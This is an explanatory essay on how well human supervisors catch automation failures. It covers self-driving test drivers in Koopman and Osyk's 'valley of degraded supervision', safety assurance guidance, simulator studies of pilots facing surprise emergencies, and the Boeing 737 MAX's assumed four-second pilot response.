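A failure counts as unhandled if the supervisor misses it, responds too late or responds wrongly. Most unhandled failures do no harm because there is often nobody in the way. The result is therefore a rate of dangerous moments, which is much higher than the crash rate.

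An example with invented numbers shows how better software can make testing more dangerous. A prototype fails once every 1,000 miles, and its driver, kept alert by the frequent failures, fails to handle 0.1% of them. That gives one unhandled failure per million miles. The engineers then improve the software so that it fails once every 10,000 miles. The driver now has days with nothing to do and misses 5% of the failures. That gives one unhandled failure every 200,000 miles, five times the earlier rate.

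Suppose the company responds with a training course that halves the misses, which would be an excellent result for a course. The driver then fails to handle 2.5% of failures, or one per 400,000 miles. The test is still 2.5 times as dangerous as it was with the worse software. To get back to one unhandled failure per million miles, the course would have to eliminate four out of five misses, reducing the unhandled share to 1%.

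A course may not prevent most of those misses. Suppose that of the 5%, four percentage points are failures the driver didn't notice in time and one is failures the driver noticed but mishandled. Perfect training in handling would remove only that one point, leaving a rate of one unhandled failure per 250,000 miles. The test would be four times more dangerous than before, even though the drivers never made a mistake once they had seen the problem.

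Better software makes testing safer only if it reduces the failure rate by a larger factor than it increases the share of failures that the supervisor fails to handle. In the example, the failure rate fell by a factor of ten and that share rose by a factor of fifty. Had the share risen only from 0.1% to 0.5%, there would have been one unhandled failure every two million miles, and testing would have become safer. The warning therefore depends on how sharply supervision worsens as the software improves, which has to be measured and cannot be derived from the formula.

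Koopman and Osyk wrote that the total failure rate includes this product, which allows for other terms. A driver can create a hazard when the automation is working, for instance by braking hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind. Drivers also make ordinary mistakes in manual mode, as when one of Uber's test cars hit a parked car. A safety case that counted only missed failures would leave out the harm caused by interventions. A company that pressed its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt might reduce missed failures but increase harmful interventions.

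The share of failures the driver misses has to come from failures that occur on the road. If a developer measures it in a simulator, or averages a driver's attention over the day, the multiplication is right only if real failures are about as easy to catch as the simulated ones and don't cluster at the moments when drivers are least attentive. The share can also differ greatly between kinds of failure, so the average depends on the mix. A prototype might have 100 failures in 100,000 miles. Ninety are so obvious that the driver misses only one in a thousand. The other ten give no sign of trouble, and the driver misses four. The engineers then fix nine-tenths of the obvious failures, which are the easy ones to find. That leaves 19 failures in the same distance, of which the driver still misses about four. The failure rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the share missed has risen from 4% to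 21%, although the driver is as attentive as before.

In that case the test is about as dangerous as before, even though the company's statistics have improved. If a driver misses a growing share of failures, that is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless someone has sorted the failures by kind. It is also a reason to doubt that a falling failure rate means the test is safer.

### Five regions of failure frequency

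Koopman and Osyk divided the range of failure rates into five regions, in order of increasing maturity.

When the automation fails constantly and dangerously, for example by trying to leave the road every few seconds, the supervisor should stop the test. Koopman and Osyk assumed that nobody would take such a car onto a public road.

When the automation fails fairly often but works most of the time, the supervisor tends to stay attentive because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes. The main risks are a badly planned or executed response and, eventually, fatigue. Training in vehicle handling can help most at this stage.

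When the car fails infrequently, the supervisor may lose focus, lose track of the situation, and respond late or wrongly. Koopman and Osyk called this range of failure rates the "valley of degraded supervision" and considered it perhaps the hardest for road testing, because the car still fails often enough to be a serious hazard but too rarely to keep the supervisor ready to respond.

A self-driving car that fails very rarely and detects most of its own failures is almost safe enough alone. Even a fairly disengaged driver can handle enough of the remaining failures, provided the car recognises the risky situation early and leaves time to take over. Carmakers expected production cars at SAE Level 3 to work roughly this way, with the car driving itself under set conditions and the driver taking over on request.

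When an autonomous system is expected to almost never fail, the supervisor is there in case that expectation is wrong. Koopman and Osyk found it difficult to say how anyone would evaluate such a supervisor.

The supervisor becomes less reliable from each region to the next, but the danger doesn't increase all the way. Invented figures for the five regions show why:

| How often the automation fails | Miles per failure | Share the driver does not handle | Miles per unhandled failure |
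|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly | 1 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Fairly often | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| Infrequently | 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
| Very infrequently, mostly with an alert | 1,000,000 | 20% | 5,000,000 |
| Practically never | 100,000,000 | 50% | 200,000,000 |

The valley ends because a driver cannot miss more than 100% of the failures, so the risk eventually falls as failures become rarer. A car that fails once in a million miles has at most one unhandled failure in a million miles, even if the driver is asleep. With a driver who misses 20% of failures, the test becomes as safe as it was in the "fairly often" row once the car fails only once in 200,000 miles. Testing is less safe at the failure rates between those two, and a developer whose software improves steadily has to test through that range.

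The table also shows how unevenly the safety case depends on the driver. The driver reduces the danger by a factor of 1,000 in the "fairly often" row, 20 in the valley, and two in the last row. The same driver's certificate supports a very different amount of credit in each.

Koopman and Osyk concluded that a developer has to revisit the safety case as the failure rate falls, because an argument that held at a higher rate may not hold at a lower one. They thought it intuitive but dangerously wrong to relax supervision as the software matures. As failures go from fairly frequent to infrequent, the developer should do more to keep supervisors vigilant and in practice, and can ease off only when the car alone is nearly as safe as a human driver.

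They thought the valley could be avoided. They drew two versions of the curve. On the lower one, for a test programme that is harder to supervise, the prototype and its driver are less safe than a conventional car for part of the curve. On the higher one, for a programme that is easier to supervise, the pair stays safe enough throughout. Training could help move a programme from the lower curve to the higher one, as could a second person in the car, shorter shifts or a camera that tracks the driver's gaze. Koopman and Osyk did not say how much each would contribute.

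### Testing the curves

The curves are hypothetical. Koopman and Osyk drew them to illustrate their reasoning and had not measured how supervisors' performance changes with a prototype's failure rate. The laboratory finding on rare targets supports the general direction, but the signals in those experiments were far more common than a failure every 10,000 miles. The Tempe crash fits the valley, but one crash is not enough to estimate a rate, and this one involved misconduct as well as inattention.

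For many years the best-known public figures on road tests were counts of disengagements. These counts can't be used to test the curves because they leave out the failures that drivers missed. Koopman called them "exactly the wrong metric" for the safety of a test. A company that expects outsiders to favor a low count also gives its drivers a reason to hesitate before taking over.

The reports that California and Singapore introduced in 2026 also don't give the share of failures that drivers missed. Neither does SAE's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), which sets out measures of how safely an automated vehicle drives but excludes the assessment of fallback, what happens when the automation can no longer continue. Without that share, the steepness of the curve remains an open question.

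A developer could estimate that share from its own recordings. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* suggests counting the times the vehicle did something dangerous and the driver did not correct it. The system has worked as intended if the driver catches the problem; otherwise, the company has been taking a risk it didn't plan to take. Reviewers could also count broken traffic rules, such as running a stop sign or failing to yield to a pedestrian, even when no harm resulted. Koopman considered near misses probably the most important thing to measure. Their definition needs to fit the situation. If the rule is three feet of clearance from a cyclist, two feet may be acceptable at walking pace in a crowded street but is a near miss at speed. He thought companies should publish at least the summary figures.

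Gathering enough of this evidence takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that unhandled failures occur less than once per million miles, a developer needs about three million miles without one, assuming that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. The rate is unlikely to stay constant, because engineers keep changing the software and each release may move the car to a different part of the curve. Deaths are too rare to be useful evidence. Cars in the United States kill roughly one pedestrian per 500 million miles, so driving five million miles without killing anyone is almost no evidence of how a test fleet compares with ordinary cars.

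Fault injection would produce failures faster, but it changes what the developer wants to measure. A trainee who faces a staged failure every ten minutes stays alert, so the pass rate from that session measures how well the driver supervises when supervision is easiest. A safety case that used that pass rate for a mature prototype, which rarely fails, would be relying on evidence from the wrong conditions.

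Measurements of attention arrive much sooner. A two-hour shift yields two hours of data on where the driver looked, whether or not the car failed. These data support only the alertness claim, and imperfectly. Still, if the proportion of time drivers kept their eyes on the road fell from one software release to the next, the developer would have evidence of a slide into the valley before anyone had missed a failure that mattered.

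### What general guidance asks of the operator

Koopman and Osyk wrote about road tests but suggested that a similar approach could help analyse production cars with capable partial automation. Developers of other supervised systems are more likely to start from general guidance on autonomous systems, which deals with the operator in several ways.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network based in Britain, comes closest to the claim about supervisable failures. One objective in its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* is that "safety-related demands on people interacting with the platform are reasonable", where the platform is the whole vehicle or other product. The club's working group gives the example of a person who monitors the system and takes over in abnormal situations, and explains that "a system cannot be made safe by asking people to perform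 unreasonable actions."

Whether a task is reasonable depends on who has to do it. The working group expects less of the general public than of "specially selected, trained and certified staff", so under this objective a qualification can justify a harder task. The group suggests using general information on people's reliability, timeliness and attentiveness to judge whether the task is within their limits, but gives no figures. A developer could meet the objective with a careful analysis of how long people can watch a screen, or with a paragraph saying that the operators are professionals. However, the group expects users of the document to justify how they interpret words such as "appropriate", which gives a reviewer grounds to reject that paragraph.

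A separate objective reads: "Appropriate training is provided for platform users and maintainers." The working group says this could include education about how the system behaves in normal and abnormal situations, and that certification and re-certification may be needed. It leaves the competence of an organisation's staff out of scope, as a matter for the organisation's wider management. The objective requires suitable training but sets no level of performance that an operator must reach afterwards.

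The working group's best idea about training is to retrain operators as software updates accumulate. Developers may update autonomous systems more often than conventional ones, and many small changes can add up to a system that the operator no longer knows. The group suggests either retraining at fixed intervals and limiting the number and scale of changes, or measuring their cumulative effect and retraining when it passes a threshold. It warns against setting the threshold high to save money. Under Koopman and Osyk's argument, a large drop in the failure rate might also call for retraining, which a measure of accumulated changes could miss. An update that makes failures ten times rarer may look minor because it leaves the controls and the car's normal behaviour unchanged, even though it greatly changes the supervisor's job.

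Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give safety engineers a process and reusable argument structures in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, published by the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. The guidance allows for systems in which a human must "monitor the autonomous operation of the [autonomous system] and intervene if required". The developer of such a system should clearly define the limits of what it does by itself and the "separation of responsibilities" between human and machine. This is a sensible first step, but defining a person's responsibilities does not show that the person can carry them out.

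Elsewhere in the guidance, Hawkins and colleagues assume that nobody will step in. Conventional systems, they write, often rely on a human operator to deal with unusual situations, but an autonomous system must deal with them safely itself because no operator is available. This cautious assumption means that a developer who wants credit for a supervisor has to add the supervisor to the analysis.

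In one of their examples, a robot moving through a building meets an object in its path. The analyst lists whether an object is there, whether the robot registers one, and which action the robot takes. In one hazardous combination, the object is there, but the robot hasn't registered it and continues at full speed. A developer with a human supervisor could add a column for what the supervisor would see or hear in each case. In this case, the supervisor would probably see or hear nothing wrong until shortly before the collision, because the robot wouldn't signal trouble over an object it hadn't registered. Filling in that column for every hazardous combination would provide much of the evidence needed for Koopman and Osyk's claim about failure patterns.

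The York guidance covers work done before a system goes into operation and leaves managing safety during operation to other processes. It could therefore accommodate evidence about a supervisor's first day more easily than evidence about the same supervisor a year later.

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a test driver's competence is not its main concern. It is more useful here for how it treats evidence after approval. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether particular claims in the safety case still hold in the field. Some of them track how often a fallback is used and how often it works. If a safety case assumes that a fallback succeeds 99% of the time but it succeeds only 90% of the time, ten times as many failures go unhandled as assumed.

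A developer could treat the test driver as a fallback of this kind, write the assumed success rate into the safety case, and check that rate against recordings every month. A certificate cannot serve as the indicator of that rate, because it does not change with the driver's performance between renewals.

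## Airline pilots in trained and surprise emergencies

Airline pilots renew their certificates more often than most supervisors of automation, and must handle faults to do so. Besides a licence, a pilot needs a type rating, a qualification to fly one model of aircraft, such as the Boeing 747. To earn it, the pilot learns that aircraft's systems and procedures, practises emergencies in a simulator and passes a check there. The pilot then takes further checks, usually every six or 12 months, for as long as they fly that model, according to Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Examiners watch the pilot deal with inserted faults, so a pass is evidence of how the pilot performs on those faults.

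### Predictable checks

Regulators require these checks to use standard scenarios. This makes them fair to candidates, and a pass means much the same at every airline. But candidates also know which faults to prepare for, so the check mainly tests whether they can carry out the response.

A standard check is good evidence about the emergencies that pilots can rehearse, but 1979 research on military pilots, which Chandra and colleagues summarise, shows how much it leaves out. Some emergencies have clear signs and a fixed response, so pilots can rehearse them until they respond immediately. In others, the signs are ambiguous or several faults occur together, and the pilot has to judge which procedure applies. A few are unforeseen and have no procedure.

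Even that evidence may become outdated between checks. Pilots have to memorise some emergency actions because they must take them before opening a checklist. In a 2005 study that Chandra and colleagues describe, Au tested 16 Boeing 737 pilots on these memory items. He told them he was designing new warning systems, so that they would not study beforehand. The pilots sat in front of a poster of the flight deck and were under no pressure, but they had trouble identifying the failure and choosing the procedure. They left out steps, added others, or used the wrong checklist.

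Au also reported that airline pilots study memory items only when a check is coming up, so they probably perform better on the check than they would at other times. The military pilots in the 1979 research reviewed theirs at least three times a month and took a test at least monthly. Those who failed could lose their flying privileges.

### The same emergency without warning

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams wanted to know why crews who had passed their checks had mishandled emergencies in several recent accidents. In an experiment published in 2013, they put 18 working 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator and presented emergencies as the pilots had practiced them in training. All 18 responded correctly each time, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the society that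 published the work. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met in training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

The emergencies were an aerodynamic stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (2023) reports that the pilots also took longer to respond when the event surprised them.

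The same pilots flew both versions, so a difference in ability between groups can't explain the result. All 18 handled the practised version, which is good evidence that most 747 pilots can, although a sample this small is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%. But their success did not reliably predict how they would do a little later, when the emergency looked different. Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills never make pilots recognise an emergency in the many forms it can take.

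Casner's team did not check how surprised the pilots were, so the experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from that of an unfamiliar situation. In an FAA study, *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* (2014), pilots also had difficulty applying what they had learned when a stall surprised them, but the researchers did not give them an expected stall for comparison.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, studied 20 airline pilots with about 7,000 flying hours on average. Each pilot was briefed on the FAA's recovery procedure and then practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. They repeated the last stall until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average.

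Every pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expected and once as a surprise, and half of them had the expected one first. For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilot that something would stall the aircraft as it crossed a landmark. For the surprise, they invented a second part of the experiment, supposedly about illusions of movement, and asked the pilot to climb at the landmark and pay attention to how it felt. Just before the aircraft reached it, they asked for a rating on a motion-sickness scale mounted beside the throttles. While the pilot was looking at the scale, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

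The researchers scored each recovery on four points taken from the FAA procedure, such as pushing the nose down before doing anything else. No pilot met more of them when surprised than when warned. Six met the same number, six met one fewer, three met two fewer and five met three fewer. On average, pilots met 1.35 fewer points when surprised, even though they had practised the manoeuvre minutes earlier. One pilot said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch."

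A safety case should use these results carefully, because all 20 pilots recovered from the surprise stall and none came near a critical safety limit. The experiment shows that surprise makes pilots follow a procedure less closely, not that they would have crashed. Some pilots also missed points of the procedure when they expected the stall, so the practice had not made them fully proficient. The researchers could not rule out that full proficiency would protect pilots against surprise. Casner's 747 pilots are some evidence that it doesn't, since they had performed the practised versions perfectly.

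A test like this is also hard to repeat. The deception worked because the pilots believed the cover story, and pilots would soon expect a trick if their airline gave them a false one at every check.

### Practice with varied failures

In 2018 the same research group published an experiment on whether different training could reduce the problem. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. Both groups flew 14 short runs with the same kinds of failure. The researchers told the control group what would fail and how to respond, and had them repeat nearly identical runs before moving on to the next failure. The other group knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers explained each failure only after the pilot had experienced it once. This group's runs mixed the failures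 together and varied the timing, the wind and the side affected.

All 20 then flew a circuit at an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with both kinds of failure, but not with their combined effect on landing. As the aircraft slows, the controls become too weak to hold it straight against the uneven thrust, so the pilot has to keep the speed up or use less power.

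| Outcome of the surprise flight | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 | 2 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |

This is a very large difference for half an hour of practice, and the way pilots were assigned to groups doesn't seem to explain it. The researchers assigned most of them at random and moved three of the more experienced ones into the control group to balance the numbers, which if anything should have helped that group. Three pilots in the control group added power when they lost control, which made the problem worse.

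Pilots with varied practice took longer to identify failures during training than pilots on the predictable course, because they had to work out each failure for themselves. An airline that compared the courses by trainees' performance during training could therefore choose the predictable one, even though it prepared pilots worse.

Varied practice helped pilots apply what they knew about uneven thrust in a new situation, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. Before the main test, the researchers gave both groups a failure unrelated to the training, an airspeed display that read lower and lower. Pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be chance.

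The training improved the pilots' understanding of the problem and their choice of action, but it did not clearly make them quicker to notice trouble. In the main test, both groups took a little over 20 seconds to name the engine failure. Such a course would therefore do less for a supervisor who, like Vasquez in Tempe, gets no useful alarm.

The pilots took the test straight after practising, so the experiment does not show how they would have performed six months later. Each also flew alone and without checklists. An airline pilot has a colleague and written procedures, which would probably have helped, so the failure rates do not estimate how often an airline crew would fail. On the other hand, everyone in a simulator knows that something may go wrong and that nobody will die, and the pilots rated the failures as only moderately surprising.

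Changing how pilots practise doesn't always have such a visible effect. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues compared two ways of teaching stall recovery to 40 airline pilots. Half flew past the successive warnings into the stall themselves, and half took over a simulation that the instructor had paused just before the stall warnings sounded. Some training experts had worried that ignoring alarms in practice would teach pilots to ignore them in flight. When a gust later stalled the aircraft unexpectedly, both groups began to push the nose down after about two and a half seconds. Those who had flown into the stalls recovered a little more gently and recognised the signs of a stall slightly better, but neither difference was statistically clear.

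### Surprise and fright

Researchers distinguish surprise, the mismatch between what people expect and what happens, from startle, the physical and emotional jolt of a sudden threat. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios, including a lightning strike, a display that went blank and heavy cargo that broke loose and slid towards the tail. During each flight, the pilots heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. The speed of the clicks showed how much mental capacity the flying left them.

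Chen and colleagues expected both startle and surprise to slow the pilots down. Pilots who reported being more startled did respond more slowly, but the researchers found no significant link between surprise and response time. This doesn't contradict the stall experiment, because sorting odd numbers from even ones is a different task from recovering an aircraft. The findings suggest that practice with unfamiliar failures addresses only part of the problem, and that pilots may also need to learn how to recover from a fright.

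A simulator can provide only a mild version of that fright. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan's *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance* (2015), a NASA review, attributes the harm to anxiety, which arises when people doubt that they can manage a threat and disrupts attention and working memory even in highly skilled experts. The review also warns that few studies had examined expert pilots under well-controlled conditions. It identifies 212 crew errors in 12 airline accidents but could not separate the effects of stress from those of workload, time pressure and lack of practice. That limitation may not matter much for a safety case, since real emergencies tend to involve all of these at once.

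### Evidence-based training

The industry has changed its training in response to this kind of evidence. In competency-based training, instructors grade abilities such as manual control, problem-solving and workload management instead of ticking off a list of manoeuvres. Evidence-based training applies the same idea to recurrent training and checks, and uses data from accidents, incidents and ordinary flights to decide what pilots should practise. A 2013 manual on evidence-based training from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, recommends varying the scenarios and the kind and timing of events in them, in a passage quoted by Landman, Groen and colleagues. European and US regulators have also added surprise and startle to their rules on training for upsets such as stalls.

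Most large American airlines use the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program, which dates from 1991 and trains crews on whole simulated flights, often based on problems that real crews have had. Chandra and colleagues note that it is difficult to produce a large library of such scenarios. If the library is small, pilots will probably hear about the scenarios from colleagues before they fly them, which makes the training predictable.

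The result of nine landings against two is good experimental support for the principle behind these programmes, but it is much harder to measure whether a whole airline's programme reduces accidents. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025) gives the recent rate of fatal accidents as 0.14 per million flights. At that rate, an airline with half a million flights a year would have one about every 14 years, so it would need decades of accident records to tell whether new training had helped. A better measure would be how pilots respond the first time they meet a scenario that nobody has described to them. An airline could collect this at every recurrent session, provided it kept the scenarios secret and recorded first attempts separately from later attempts after coaching.

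New scenarios alone will not restore a skill that pilots seldom use. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* describes a 2019 warning from the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from an undesired state. AirlineRatings also reports a survey in which 92% of respondents wanted more training in unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight. In 2022 the FAA issued guidance that covers manual flying. These reports are consistent with Bainbridge's account of fading skill, but a survey of opinion doesn't show how quickly the skill fades or how much practice is needed to maintain it.

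### Malfunctions in service

Pilots deal with malfunctions far more often than the accident figures suggest. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the largest North American pilots' union, reports that pilots intervene to manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights. The figure comes from audits in which observers ride along on ordinary flights. Chandra and colleagues cite the same kind of audit more cautiously, saying that malfunctions were a threat to managing the flight path on 20% of normal flights. That figure measures how often crews face malfunctions, not how many they handle well. The union also has an interest in the answer because it opposes proposals to fly airliners with one pilot.

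Even so, the two figures together are strong evidence in the crews' favour. If malfunctions arise on 200,000 of every million flights and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal accident, crews and aircraft together cope with almost all malfunctions. The figures don't give a human success rate, because many of these malfunctions must be minor and the aircraft's backup systems also help prevent accidents. Pilots also get regular practice at dealing with malfunctions, which a test driver in a mature prototype lacks.

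In a 2005 study that Chandra and colleagues describe, Roelen and Wever examined 476 accidents worldwide from 1990 to 2000 and compared what the pilots did with the manufacturer's procedures. Pilots responded inappropriately in 25% of cases in the oldest aircraft and 4% in the newest. These rates are low for a sample of accidents, since a malfunction that the crew handles well often doesn't cause one. Roelen and Wever probably also overcounted errors, because they marked pilots wrong for following their own airline's instructions where these differed from the manufacturer's.

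The gap between old and new aircraft makes it harder to credit the type rating, since pilots need one for both. Better warnings and displays probably explain much of the gap, and differences between the airlines that fly old aircraft and those that fly new ones may too.

Perez Gago's MIT thesis, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (2025), extended the comparison to accident and incident investigations from 2000 to 2024. Crews of newer aircraft again responded appropriately more often. Their handling of hydraulic and electrical failures had improved since the 1990s, helped by messages that identified the failure. Their handling remained poor when the failure was in the automatic flight systems they supervise or the instruments they use to check those systems, and such messages made little difference in these cases.

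Pilots' own reports are less favourable. Burian and Barshi, whose 2003 study Chandra and colleagues also summarise, found 107 relevant accounts of emergencies and abnormal events in a US database of voluntary reports. Only 25 described situations the crew had handled well. Pilots are more likely to report an event that went badly, so the true share must be higher. More usefully, the study found that pilots usually resolved the emergencies they had trained for but often felt ill prepared for others. This matches what Casner's team saw in the simulator.

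A 1998 aerospace industry study bears on Koopman and Osyk's argument about maturing automation. Over the previous 20 years, engines had become much more reliable, so crews faced fewer engine malfunctions. But the number of accidents per flight in which a crew responded wrongly to a malfunction had stayed about the same. Crews must therefore have been mishandling a larger share of malfunctions, even though the pilots held valid licences and type ratings. Part of the study's explanation was that pilots no longer began their careers as flight engineers, a job in which they had learned engines thoroughly.

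Some crews have also succeeded in emergencies that no check could have prepared them for. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, examined 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. In one, United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, the pilots had lost all hydraulic control and steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than half of the people on board survived. Sarter and colleagues found that crews in such accidents recognised when a checklist did not fit and worked out solutions by trial and error. They credited good communication, calmness, persistence and a background in military flying, most of which a type rating doesn't record. Because they selected accidents in which the crew succeeded, their study shows that skilled crews can manage such emergencies but can't establish how often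 they do.

It may be possible to calculate how often pilots respond successfully to emergencies. In *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety*, McCollum describes work at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Its researchers searched five years of data from 30 million flights for stalls and for aircraft that came too close together, and narrowed the data to 16,000 flight records. They used data from the onboard recorders to measure how long each step of the response took, whether the crew followed the right order, and how much time was available. They then calculated the probability that a crew would run out of time or make a mistake, much as the NRC's method does for nuclear operators, and they hope to adapt the NRC's software.

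McCollum gives no error rates. If MITRE publishes them, airlines can compare how crews handle a stall in service with how the same crews handle one in a check. Stalls in service test working pilots without warning, so researchers don't need a cover story to surprise them.

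## The Boeing 737 MAX and assumed pilot response

An aircraft's maker has to predict how pilots will respond to a fault before any of them meets it in service. This prediction goes into the safety assessment and helps determine how much protection the engineers build in. Boeing predicted that any trained crew would respond quickly and correctly to a fault in one automatic function on the 737 MAX. Two crews did not respond as predicted, and 346 people died in two crashes less than five months apart.

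### MCAS and the crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

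The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version of MCAS, which activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds later. Two cutout switches disconnected the electric trim motor, after which the pilots had to trim by hand.

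On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and MCAS activated again. Later in the flight, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few activations, and all 189 people on board died.

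On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right shortly after take-off. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS activation. After the second, the crew talked about the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim briefly responded to the pilots, which suggests that the motor was connected again. MCAS activated five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

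A different crew had met the fault on the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. After several activations, the captain used the cutout switches, turned the motor back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The pilots trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

### How assumed pilot response removed a backup

Aircraft makers rate the severity of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how reliable and how redundant the system has to be. A catastrophic failure would probably kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft. A major failure may reduce control or increase the crew's workload.

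Boeing rated the hazard of unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. According to the NTSB, Boeing based this rating on its conclusions that pilots would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column getting heavier, and that they could return to level flight with the column or the trim. It also concluded that if the unwanted movement continued, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the established procedure for that fault. Boeing made similar assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

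The rating affected the design of MCAS, which used only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, notes that Boeing had not rated the failure severely enough to require a second sensor. The report quotes FAA guidance that rules out designs in which the failure of one component causes a catastrophe. Had Boeing assumed that some crews would respond too late, and rated the failure as catastrophic, it could not have justified relying on one sensor, and using a second would have made safety less dependent on the pilots' response.

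Boeing had built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

In March 2016, late in the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing made MCAS more powerful by raising the maximum distance it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and letting it work at low speeds. The NTSB found that pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator and the ratings stayed the same. But the chief project engineer, who approved MCAS, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

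### Four seconds to respond

The assumed response time came from FAA guidance for test flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. A test pilot who knows that a fault is coming could correct it unrealistically fast, so under the guidance test pilots wait before responding, often for one second to represent recognition and three more to represent reaction. Manufacturers seem to have turned this delay into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

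For MCAS, the calculation was

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds ≈ 1.1 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of that size. MCAS would take about nine seconds at the same rate to reach its limit of 2.5 degrees, so a crew that took ten seconds to respond would face more than twice the movement Boeing had assumed.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so nobody had to show that one second was long enough. The panel also cited Casner's experiment, in which the 747 pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows even when they expected the event.

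Boeing had its own evidence that pilots might not respond as quickly as assumed. In November 2012 an engineer emailed colleagues about simulator tests in which the stabiliser ran away during a tightening turn. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the fault and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots quick enough to justify rating the failure as hazardous. He suggested that the alternative was to assume some pilots would not recognise it in time and rate it as catastrophic.

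That was the right question, but answering it required data from more pilots, because two people cannot show whether a slow response happens half the time or once in a thousand. The tightening turn was also harsher than ordinary flight, so the result did not translate directly into a rating for normal flight. Still, Boeing had evidence against the claim that trained pilots respond within four seconds. Between 2015 and 2018, six of its internal documents gave four seconds as the typical response time and described a response of more than ten seconds as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had given the FAA this result.

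The crews' responses on the three flights were closer to the slow test pilot's. On each flight the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, although pressing a trim switch would have stopped it. The Ethiopian captain began to trim about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. Boeing also counted pulling on the column as a way to counter the fault, and the pilots may have done that sooner. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim immediately to relieve the force on the column, and none of the three crews did.

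Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about pilots' response time were incorrect, as CBS News reported.

### The alerts missing from the simulator

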